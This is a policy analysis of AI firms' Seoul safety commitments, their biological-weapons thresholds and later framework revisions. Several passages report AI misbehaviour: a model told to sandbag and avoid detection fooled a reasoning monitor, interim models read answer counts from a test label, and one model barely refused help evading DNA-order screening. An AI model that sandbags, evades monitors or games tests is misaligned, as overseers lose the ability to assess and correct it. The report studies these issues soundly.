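| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the beta version of its framework |
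| May 2024, before the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| July 2024 | Magic, not yet a signatory, publishes its policy |
| 2024, month uncertain | Naver publishes its framework |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's second version takes effect |
| 21–22 November 2024 | The UK holds a conference in San Francisco to help signatories |
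| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign separate safety commitments |
| Early February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft publish their first frameworks, xAI publishes a draft, and Google DeepMind revises its framework |
| 7 February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |

Bengio and colleagues list Naver's framework as a 2024 document, which adds a date to the compliance record. If that date is right, Naver met the deadline with at least five weeks to spare, though its framework set no threshold.

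At first, the companies influenced the governments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as inspired by the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Google DeepMind's case is less clear, because it published its policy in the same month as the summit and may have known what the governments were about to request. If so, the Seoul process had an effect before anyone signed, which a count starting on 21 May would miss.

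### Signs that the date mattered

Thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed. Seven of the thirteen had probably published at least a draft by 19 February 2025, five of them between 1 and 11 February. If seven companies had each picked a random day between the Seoul summit and the end of the Paris summit, the chance of five or more picking one of those eleven days would be about one in 400,000. The cluster is therefore not a coincidence, but the calculation doesn't show what caused it.

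Events after the summit also suggest that the date mattered. By December 2025, METR had found no first frameworks from the original signatories that missed the deadline, apart from the full version of xAI's draft. Models kept improving throughout 2025, so if concern about biological risk had been the main motive, some of the remaining companies should have published that year. A deadline explains the pattern better, because companies that meant to comply hurried to finish and the others had no new date to meet.

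xAI's draft is the clearest single case. A company that writes a safety policy for its own reasons can wait until the policy is finished. xAI instead released a draft in time for the summit and the full version six months later. It probably wanted to have something to show on the day.

A reference to the Seoul commitments in a company's framework is weaker evidence that the deadline made a difference. It shows that the company wanted recognition for keeping its promise, but any signatory with a framework had good reason to mention the promise, even if it would have published the framework anyway.

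The British government also gave signatories practical help. In September 2024, it announced a conference in San Francisco on how to put the Seoul commitments into practice (*UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*). The Centre for the Governance of AI and the government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) organised the conference and invited about 100 people from the signatory companies and research organisations.

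The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* reproduces the call for submissions. Signatories could present their current or draft frameworks, or parts of them, for feedback. The organisers wanted to discuss how to improve thresholds and check that they were adequate, whether to base them on capabilities alone, and who should set them. They also asked what resources would help companies that had not yet written a framework.

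The conference took place eleven weeks before the deadline, which left time to improve a draft but not much time to start one. The promise could plausibly have influenced the published texts through this conference. But the call for submissions only describes what was planned, and it doesn't identify which companies brought drafts or what they changed afterwards. None of the listed topics was specifically about biological weapons.

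Some of the guidance on writing frameworks came too late. In *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) summarised what companies, governments and researchers had learned about writing an effective framework. They submitted the paper on 5 February, five days before the summit, when most of the frameworks due that week must have been nearly final.

### Other pressures on the same companies

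Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to test their models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as part of the voluntary commitments that they and four other companies were the first to make to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on how well public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed that they had kept those commitments, and the average was 54%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

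All six Forum members had a threshold for biological weapons by the Paris deadline. Of the other ten original signatories, only G42 did. The members probably kept this part of the Seoul promise more often because they were large or well-funded, had staff who already worked on these risks, and had reputations to protect. The promise seems to have mainly influenced companies that were already inclined to keep it.

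The White House commitments are still a weak rival explanation for the thresholds. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had been under those commitments for ten months when they went to Seoul, and none of them had published a threshold. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* recorded on the day of the announcement that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done anything towards setting thresholds. Meta was already doing some testing for chemical and biological risks, though the comment judged it insufficient. The earlier commitments may have prepared these companies to write a threshold, but something else led them to publish one.

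The British government's 2023 request, which it supported with guidance in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, had a similarly limited result. Companies responded before Bletchley, and Alaga and colleagues cite a review that compared the companies' statements with 42 recommended practices. But a company could answer the request with a general statement of policy, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still had no threshold six months later. The Seoul commitments added an explicit promise to set thresholds and a date for publishing them.

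European law is a stronger alternative explanation. In January 2025, the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies could see what it was likely to require. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports that the second draft already required a safety framework with tiers of risk, including a level that would be unacceptable without safeguards. Any large company selling models in Europe therefore had a reason to start writing something very similar to a Seoul framework.

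The draft European code required companies to give their frameworks to a regulator, whereas the Seoul commitments required them to publish. The code was also unfinished, so a company concerned only with European law would have done better to wait for the final text. European law could explain why companies were preparing frameworks that winter, but not why five of them published within the same eleven days.

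The effect of pressure from other companies is harder to separate from the effect of the promise. By May 2024, according to the Effective Altruism Forum comment, people mostly said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. Microsoft or Meta could have wanted to join that group without a government asking them to. But peer pressure alone set no deadline, and it had not led either company to publish a plan in the eight months since Anthropic published its first. The Seoul commitments probably strengthened that pressure by having sixteen companies make the same promise with the same deadline, when outsiders could compare them.

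The case that the deadline made a difference is strongest for G42. It had made no White House pledge and was not a member of the Forum, so Seoul was its main public promise. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the deadline more likely changed the timing, since European and Californian rules would probably have led them to write a framework within a year or so. An earlier threshold still has some value because it gives outsiders something to check while models are approaching the dangerous level.

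### Companies that made no Seoul promise

Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign should help to isolate the effect of the promise, and the White House group includes both. Ten of its sixteen companies also joined the Seoul commitments, counting Nvidia, which joined in February 2025. METR lists frameworks from eight of those ten, and six of the eight have a threshold for biological weapons. METR lists no framework from the six companies that did not join: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

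Most of the difference between eight out of ten and none out of six probably reflects the kinds of companies in the two groups. Palantir and Salesforce, for example, are not known for building frontier models, and a company without one has little reason to sign or to set a threshold. Also, three of the eight had already published before Seoul.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are a better match because both build highly capable models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, neither has signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, but they haven't published one either. Signing therefore made no visible difference among these five Chinese companies, although DeepSeek and Alibaba taken alone fit the view that companies publish thresholds only if they have promised to.

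In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a different set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a think tank under China's industry ministry had announced. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the Seoul text. Both include promises to test models for severe threats and to be open about what models can do, sometimes in identical language. Unlike the Chinese commitments, the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one. The closest Chinese equivalent that Pistillo quotes is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

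DeepSeek's lack of a threshold therefore breaks no promise, and it fits the idea that companies rarely publish a threshold if nobody asks for one. But being asked is not always enough, because the Seoul governments asked the Chinese signatories for thresholds and did not get them. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to signal its support for AI. If so, a promise to two foreign governments was unlikely to outweigh Beijing's wishes.

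Broader safety grades do not separate signatories from non-signatories either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) failed both Zhipu, a signatory, and DeepSeek, a non-signatory. A year later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported failing grades for DeepSeek and two signatories, xAI and Mistral AI. These grades cover much more than thresholds, but they show that signing is a poor guide to a company's wider approach to safety.

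Magic published an illustrative biological threshold in July 2024, when it had not signed the Seoul commitments. It may have been copying the leading companies or responding to the attention that the Seoul summit had created. A company could therefore publish a threshold without signing, and the record of the Chinese signatories shows that signing did not ensure publication.

### Whether the deadline produced worse frameworks

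Companies that write a policy to meet a date may do it badly. SaferAI's overall scores seem to support this worry. The scores of the twelve companies with frameworks fall into two groups:

| Group | Companies and scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by the time of Seoul | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| Framework after Seoul | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, xAI 16%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 16% |

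The early group scores almost twice as high, but this doesn't prove that the deadline lowered quality. The nine later companies did not all write to the deadline. Magic published before it signed, Naver published in 2024, and NVIDIA may have missed the date altogether. The four companies whose thresholds the deadline could have produced average 20%, the same as Google DeepMind. (G42 raises that average, and SaferAI helped to write its framework.)

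The early companies also had more time to improve their frameworks. SaferAI scored Anthropic's version of May 2025, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions it scored also came out after the February 2025 summit. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft were still on their first versions. A fair test of the deadline would compare first versions from both groups, but SaferAI's review does not score the early companies' first versions.

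More importantly, the groups differed before there was a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks before anyone set them a date, which suggests that they cared more about the subject or had more people working on it. They would probably have written better frameworks than Cohere or Naver under any timetable. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the White House commitments, where companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. Early adopters can therefore do better even if no company rushed to publish.

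Comparing average scores can also mislead. If the deadline caused all nine later companies to publish, it lowered the average score of published frameworks from 29% to 19% without making any existing framework worse. Without the deadline, each of those nine companies might have published no framework. Outsiders are probably better off with an 18% framework from Amazon than with none, provided they don't mistake it for a good one.

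On some points, the later companies did better than the early ones. SaferAI found that only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the steps that could lead to harm. Such detail is relevant because, under Commitment II, companies should give specific examples of intolerable risk. Meta's first framework included scenarios for chemical and biological weapons, and the company scored 41% for this kind of work, the highest of the twelve. Meta may have been responding to the Seoul text or may have preferred to work from scenarios, but its framework suggests that a deadline can produce more than poor imitations of earlier frameworks.

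The later companies also led on several governance criteria. G42 scored 90% for committing to outside audits, and Naver scored 90% for giving its board, or the board's risk committee, the final decision. Companies outside the five that SaferAI considered the leaders in AI capability had the highest score on 16 of its 65 criteria. One explanation SaferAI offered is that a company far from the frontier can promise more because it expects to have to do less.

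There is little direct evidence that rushing to meet the deadline made the policies worse. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, but the draft was in some ways stronger than the full version it took longer to write. According to SaferAI, the draft committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately. The full version dropped the testing commitment and said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. Magic's biological threshold is weaker than most, but Magic was under no deadline when it published. For the other companies, the scores do not show whether a weak policy was rushed or whether the company would never have written a better one.

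### How the three oldest thresholds changed

Comparing each early company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its size and general attitude to safety stay roughly the same. If the Seoul commitments raised standards, the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI should have been better on 10 February 2025 than on 21 May 2024.

| Company | Wording at the Seoul summit | Wording at the Paris deadline | Main change |
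|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | Specifies who gets help and with which weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Significant help for non-experts with known biological threats, or for experts with novel ones | CBRN levels that refer to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | Adds chemical, radiological and nuclear threats |
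| OpenAI | "Meaningfully improved assistance" with CBRN threats | The same | None |

OpenAI's text is the simplest to judge. Its beta framework of December 2023 was still in force at the Paris deadline, so the Seoul commitments had not changed the wording of its threshold. Pistillo reported in January 2025 that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant. The risk was no longer distant, since OpenAI had already rated its o1 model's CBRN risk as "medium", one level below "high". OpenAI published its revision, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, two months after the summit. If it had seen the deadline as a date for improving its threshold, it would have tried to finish that work sooner.

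Anthropic's threshold improved. The 2023 version covered catastrophic misuse in general, so an assessor first had to decide how much a model increased the risk of a catastrophe. The October 2024 version described a person and a task, which is easier to test. It was still incomplete, because Anthropic had not defined the thresholds that would require its next level of safeguards, ASL-4. By May 2025, after the deadline, it had added one for help to state weapons programmes.

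Anthropic attributed the October revision to what it had learned in its first year of using the policy. The timing fits that explanation, since the new version took effect thirteen months after the first and almost four months before the Paris summit. The Seoul commitments may have added some urgency, but Anthropic would probably have made much the same change without them.

Google DeepMind's revision fits the deadline best because it came out in the days before the summit. The February 2025 version also added chemical weapons. The first framework had levels only for biological threats, so a model that helped only with chemical weapons would not have reached any of its weapons levels. The ministers in Seoul had named both types of weapon the day after the companies made their promise, so Google DeepMind may have been responding to them. It may equally have been catching up with Anthropic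 and OpenAI, whose policies already covered all CBRN weapons.

The new wording was also more specific in some respects, since it referred to a kind of laboratory help and a kind of agent. Version 3.0 replaced those phrases with "uplift in reference scenarios", and SaferAI then lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining thresholds. Even if the deadline prompted the improvement, the promise did not stop the company from reversing part of it.

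None of the three companies had made its threshold properly testable by the deadline, although they had known how to do so since before Seoul. As Pistillo notes, the British guidance of 2023 had already recommended "specific, testable observations" on which several observers with the same information would agree. The Seoul text contains a looser version of that requirement. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the Midas Project still found vague risk thresholds across the companies it assessed. The deadline seems to have made little difference to the testability of old or new thresholds, which is what matters most to an outside assessor.

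### Evidence that would settle the matter

Dated drafts would be the best evidence. If Amazon had a biological threshold in an internal draft before May 2024, the Seoul commitments did not cause the company to write one, though they may have caused Amazon to publish it. If work began in June 2024 and the project plan gave the Paris summit as its due date, that would be close to conclusive evidence that the deadline had an effect. Drafts could also help to distinguish the effect of the promise from that of European law. A text written mainly for the EU would probably follow the code's risk tiers, and the company's European lawyers would have commented on it.

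Researchers could use the papers from the San Francisco conference to check whether the organisers' help changed the companies' thresholds. The organisers intended to publish most of the submissions, lightly edited. If a signatory submitted a draft threshold in November 2024, researchers could compare it with the February 2025 version and with the feedback the company received. Better wording after specific criticism would be good evidence that the Seoul process improved the threshold's quality as well as its timing.

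Interviews, especially with former employees who worked on the frameworks, could fill some of the gaps. Companies have an interest in presenting a safety policy as their own idea, and officials have an interest in crediting the summit, so neither account would be enough alone. Researchers should also interview people at companies that published nothing. If staff at Mistral AI or Inflection AI started a framework and abandoned it after the summit, that would show the deadline had some effect, but not enough to get the framework published. The promise had no effect at a company where nobody started one.

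Governments could have collected much of this evidence at the time. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments require companies to report, for example after six months, what they have done about each commitment and whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. For the Seoul signatories, that report would have been due in November 2024, the month of the San Francisco conference. The British government would then have had almost three months before the Paris deadline to press the companies that had not started.

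## Checking what companies did when models neared the thresholds

Under commitment IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue developing or deploying it only if the company assesses that safeguards keep the remaining risk below that threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have had to apply this rule to biology since mid-2025. Both now rate their strongest models as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological weapons, and have released them with extra safeguards. No signatory appears to have withheld a finished model from all customers because of biological risk.

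### How to check one model

Most of the evidence is in the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that companies usually publish on the day of release. The check has five steps:

1. Find the card, and note whether the company published it by the release date.
2. Compare the chemical and biological test results with the warning levels the company set for them.
3. Find the company's judgement on the threshold, and note whether it is a finding or a precaution.
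4. List the safeguards the company applied because of that judgement.
5. Look for a statement of the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

GPT-6 Astra is a good model to practise on because OpenAI published the model's scores and warning levels on release day. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold, which concerns novices and known threats. It reports four more for the Critical threshold, which concerns experts and novel threats, or a model that does all the work itself.

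| Test | Threshold | Warning level | Astra's score | Past the warning level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 45.4% | No |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 90.0% | Yes |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.5% | Yes |
| Predicting how well viral vectors package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | No |
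| Predicting protein function | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Predicting virus–host interaction | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Predicting virus evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 | No |

The scores for the High tests count every refusal as a correct answer. Astra got 63% of the tacit-knowledge questions right, which is below the warning level. It declined to answer another 16 of the 60 questions fully, and counting those as correct added 27 points. OpenAI counts refusals this way because a model trained to refuse would otherwise seem to know less than it does. Leaving the refusals out gives a score of about 86%, so the result doesn't depend on counting them as correct.

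The judgement is less clear, because the card gives two versions of it. In the summary, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches High. In the detailed section, it treats Astra as High as a precaution and adds that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". The detailed section is the better guide because it gives the reasoning.

The safeguards include training the model to refuse and using classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

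Outsiders can only partly check the last step, because OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't quantify that standard. They can confirm that OpenAI made the assessment commitment IV calls for, but not that its conclusion was right. For chemical weapons, the check fails earlier, at the second step, because all eight tests are about biology.

### The first models to reach a threshold

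In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its deep research tool was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", as METR records. Anthropic was the first company to act on a warning of this kind.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers trials in which people tried to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, red-teaming by experts and several sets of virology questions. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model could help enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, combines filters against dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without it.

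The decision was cautious, but about a week earlier Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that process the model weights. Stopping such insiders is much harder than stopping outside criminals, so it may be reasonable to leave that requirement for a higher level. But Anthropic should expect suspicion for making the change just before it had to comply.

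On 17 July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry and activate the associated safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. It then treated the GPT-5 thinking model the same way. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the High rating applied to all three models in a new family, including the smallest, Luna.

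High has therefore become OpenAI's normal rating. That is a good reason to keep the safeguards on, but it also means the High threshold no longer gives any warning about a particular new model, so that warning now has to come from the Critical threshold.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's alert level for CBRN weapons, which is below the critical level. The company added safeguards as a precaution while it continued its assessment.

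Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. That judgement depends on estimates of harm, because the company defines its threshold by additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind based the estimates on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and called them highly uncertain because there is little historical data. It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were rating their own leading models as at or possibly past a threshold. The ratings could differ because of the models, but they could as easily differ because the companies define their thresholds differently.

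### From "cannot rule out" to "has"

The 2025 decisions were precautions, made without anyone having established that a model had crossed the threshold. A company that acts this way does not have to wait for proof, which might arrive only after an attack. It can also say that it has gone further than it promised.

That second argument has become much harder to make. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has "CB-1 capabilities", which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI's wording has moved in the same direction. Its system card, as quoted in the newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Once a company makes such a finding, the duties in commitment IV clearly apply.

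| Model | Company's judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold | ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution | High safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert level reached | Extra safeguards, further assessment |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Critical level not reached | Release |
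| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Almost all biology requests blocked in Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, as a precaution; not Critical | High safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Has CB-1 capabilities; not CB-2, with some uncertainty | Same biological safeguards as Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Meets High | High safeguards, one corrected before release |

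A company's finding about one model does not carry over to the next. For Claude Fable 5.2, readers can check whether Anthropic has become more or less certain about CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. For Gemini 4, they can check whether the model has reached the CBRN level that Gemini 3 Pro had not, and whether Google DeepMind published its reasoning along with the finding.

### Doubt at the higher thresholds

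In 2025, Anthropic applied its next set of safeguards because it was unsure whether a model had reached the lower threshold, but it has not treated uncertainty about the higher threshold the same way.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June 2026 but said this judgement was much less clear than the one on CB-1. It also acknowledged that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too, again with some uncertainty. It was more definite that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds.

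Anthropic can reasonably reply that being unsure about something differs from being unable to rule it out, and that a model can significantly help a well-funded team without meeting CB-2, which requires it to replace the rarest experts.

Anthropic adopted that definition on 26 May 2026, only two weeks before it released Fable 5. In April it had said that many existing models already crossed the old threshold, read literally. The old wording was therefore badly drafted, and Anthropic was right to fix it. But the change also decided whether Fable 5, a much stronger model about to go on sale, crossed the threshold, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the new wording. The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that it did not use the new definition to relax anything and launched Fable 5 with the strictest biological restrictions of any model in the table.

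OpenAI used numerical test results to argue that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical, which makes its argument easier to check. The closest result was on viral vectors, where Astra reached 88% of the warning level and did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. On the protein and virus–host tests, it reached 67% and 60%. Under Commitment II, companies agreed to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, and few have published anything this specific. OpenAI also ran the Critical tests on a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, so refusals cannot explain the low scores.

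The warning levels themselves are less well founded. OpenAI introduced three of the four tests in this card, so nobody outside the company could have seen their levels before the results. It consulted 14 outside experts, wrote that setting a level was difficult for each new test, and expects to change the methods and levels as it learns more. It also retired two older tests. In one of them, some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label left in the test environment.

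A more awkward problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

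Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But the case against a Critical rating rests entirely on low scores, which sandbagging would also produce. Mowshowitz had the same worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results on the Critical tests improved only slightly. The review concludes, without much confidence, that the model probably does not deserve a Critical rating.

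### What an outside tester changed

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also worked on xAI's test, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found no distinct jump in biological capability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two other sets of questions.

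More importantly, SecureBio found that the new model, with its classifiers switched off, refused 2.1% of requests for help getting round the checks that suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA. Switching off the classifiers left the model's own training as the only safeguard. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request in this condition.

SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a corrected version that refused all of them. Customers were never going to use the faulty version without other safeguards, and every version with full production safeguards blocked the requests throughout. But an attacker may get past a classifier, or OpenAI may switch classifiers off for trusted users, which would leave the model's training as the remaining safeguard.

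This is better evidence for step four of the check than a company's own list of safeguards, because an outsider tested one layer at a time, found a failure, and confirmed the repair. But the schedule was tight. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A problem that took longer than three weeks to find would have reached the public.

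### Whether any company has held a model back

Claude Fable 5 is the closest example of a model withheld on biological grounds. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with different safeguards and customers. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with "almost all biology queries blocked", according to its later post on improving those safeguards. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Vetted organisations can apply for direct access to Mythos 5.

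Anthropic said it blocked nearly all biology requests because dangerous and ordinary biology are hard to tell apart, and sophisticated attackers know how to make a harmful task look like routine research. It cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. The block let the company release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise filter, but legitimate biologists lost access to the strongest public model for their own subject.

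OpenAI has also given customers different levels of access. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a life sciences model with "trust-based access". In both cases the company released the model but withheld a capability from most people, which commitment IV allows.

Actual delays and pauses have had causes other than biological risk. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the US government's request. It rated the models High in both hacking and biology, but did not give biology as the reason for the limited release. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, it encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored all use of it with tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. A large training run also stopped, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

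That episode matters for biology because OpenAI's framework applies the same rule to both subjects, requiring safeguards at Critical during development as well as before release. OpenAI has now interrupted valuable work under that rule, and it applied the precautionary standard at this higher threshold by acting when it could not rule Critical out. An assessor can fairly expect it to do the same if a future model passes one of the four biological warning levels.

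No company has stopped a model over biology, and there are innocent explanations for this. Few customers need help with the most dangerous parts of the subject, so a company can block that help and lose little revenue. Blocking help with hacking would lose more, because ordinary software work uses the same skills. Also, only the higher thresholds would require a halt in development, and no company says its models have reached them.

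However, the absence of a halt is not evidence that the halting commitments work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A company could also have shelved a model without outsiders knowing. The commitment is tested most at companies that publish their weights, because anyone can remove the filters from a downloaded model, so withholding the weights may be the only lasting safeguard.

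### How the frameworks changed after Paris

The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. The main revisions since the Paris deadline mostly meet that condition, though some only barely do.

| Revision | Main change for biological risk | Public reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | New High and Critical thresholds, baseline of 2021, clause on rivals | Yes |
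| xAI, first full version, August 2025 | Draft's capability thresholds removed, limit on answers added | No clear justification |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Specific descriptions replaced by "uplift in reference scenarios" | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to stop regardless of rivals dropped | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Lower "tracked" level added | Yes, but easy to miss |
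| Anthropic, revision of 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten | Yes, in a phrase |

**OpenAI** said version 2 of its framework was meant to focus on risks that met explicit criteria and to make the requirements clearer. The revision dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the main category, which had covered all CBRN threats. It also let OpenAI deploy a model rated High if it had sufficient safeguards, whereas the 2023 framework had required a score of "medium" or lower after mitigation.

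The new rule differs less from the old one than its weaker wording suggests. The old score already took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could bring a dangerous model down to "medium" by adding enough of them. The new version separates what the model can do from how well the company has contained it, which is an improvement for anyone checking commitment IV. The fixed baseline is also an improvement, but the clause on rivals is not.

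Google DeepMind (2025) said version 3.0 was meant to address risks "in proportion to their severity". It said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and that it now described its assessments in more detail, including explicit decisions on whether a risk was acceptable. SaferAI gave the new thresholds a lower score, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of sharper definitions. Both may be right, since a company can focus on a more serious kind of harm but describe it less precisely, which would still make the threshold harder for outsiders to apply.

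Version 3.1 made the framework stricter by adding a lower level. It was the only version without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company explained the change in an addition to the September 2025 post, and the framework has a section on past updates and changes. That meets the Seoul requirement, but announcing a change where people would notice it would be better practice, particularly when the change is to the company's credit.

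Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the version most relevant to commitment IV, because it weakened the 2023 policy's promise to pause. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises to delay mainly if Anthropic has a significant lead.

In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote to show its reasons, Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem" because the overall danger depends on several developers. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence over research and policy. Anthropic also added public risk reports and a plan for future safety work, so outsiders have more to read than before.

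The argument is serious and may well be correct about what would happen, but it is an argument against the promise Anthropic made in Seoul rather than an interpretation of it. The commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" has no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. The Seoul text requires reasons for a change, and Anthropic gave them. On the more natural reading of that clause, though, a company may change how it keeps a commitment but must still keep it.

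Version 3.0 also dropped hacking as a category. In the previous version, Anthropic had promised to work out a threshold for hacking later, but Anterola and colleagues note that the company removed the category without doing so. The biology thresholds remained, so the change does not directly affect the chem-bio record, but it shows that a company can remove a whole subject from its framework.

In August 2025, xAI replaced the capability thresholds in its draft with a numerical limit on answers to restricted questions. That limit mainly measures refusals, though xAI could argue that a number is worth more than a description and that nobody should hold it to a draft.

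xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between the two documents, without publishing a model card. At release, outsiders could read the draft policy's thresholds, which xAI was about to delete, but had no test results to compare with them. xAI may have kept Commitment IV internally, but outsiders could not tell. It did publish a model card for the later Grok 4.20.

These cases support a general complaint in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments have become weaker without clear justification. The paper proposes an easy remedy, a log of every change and the reason for it. Without one, outsiders have to compare two long documents line by line, and still cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a weaker commitment.

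### Clauses about competitors

Three of the leading frameworks now make some safeguards depend on what other companies do. They do so in different ways.

OpenAI's version 2 has the most explicit clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

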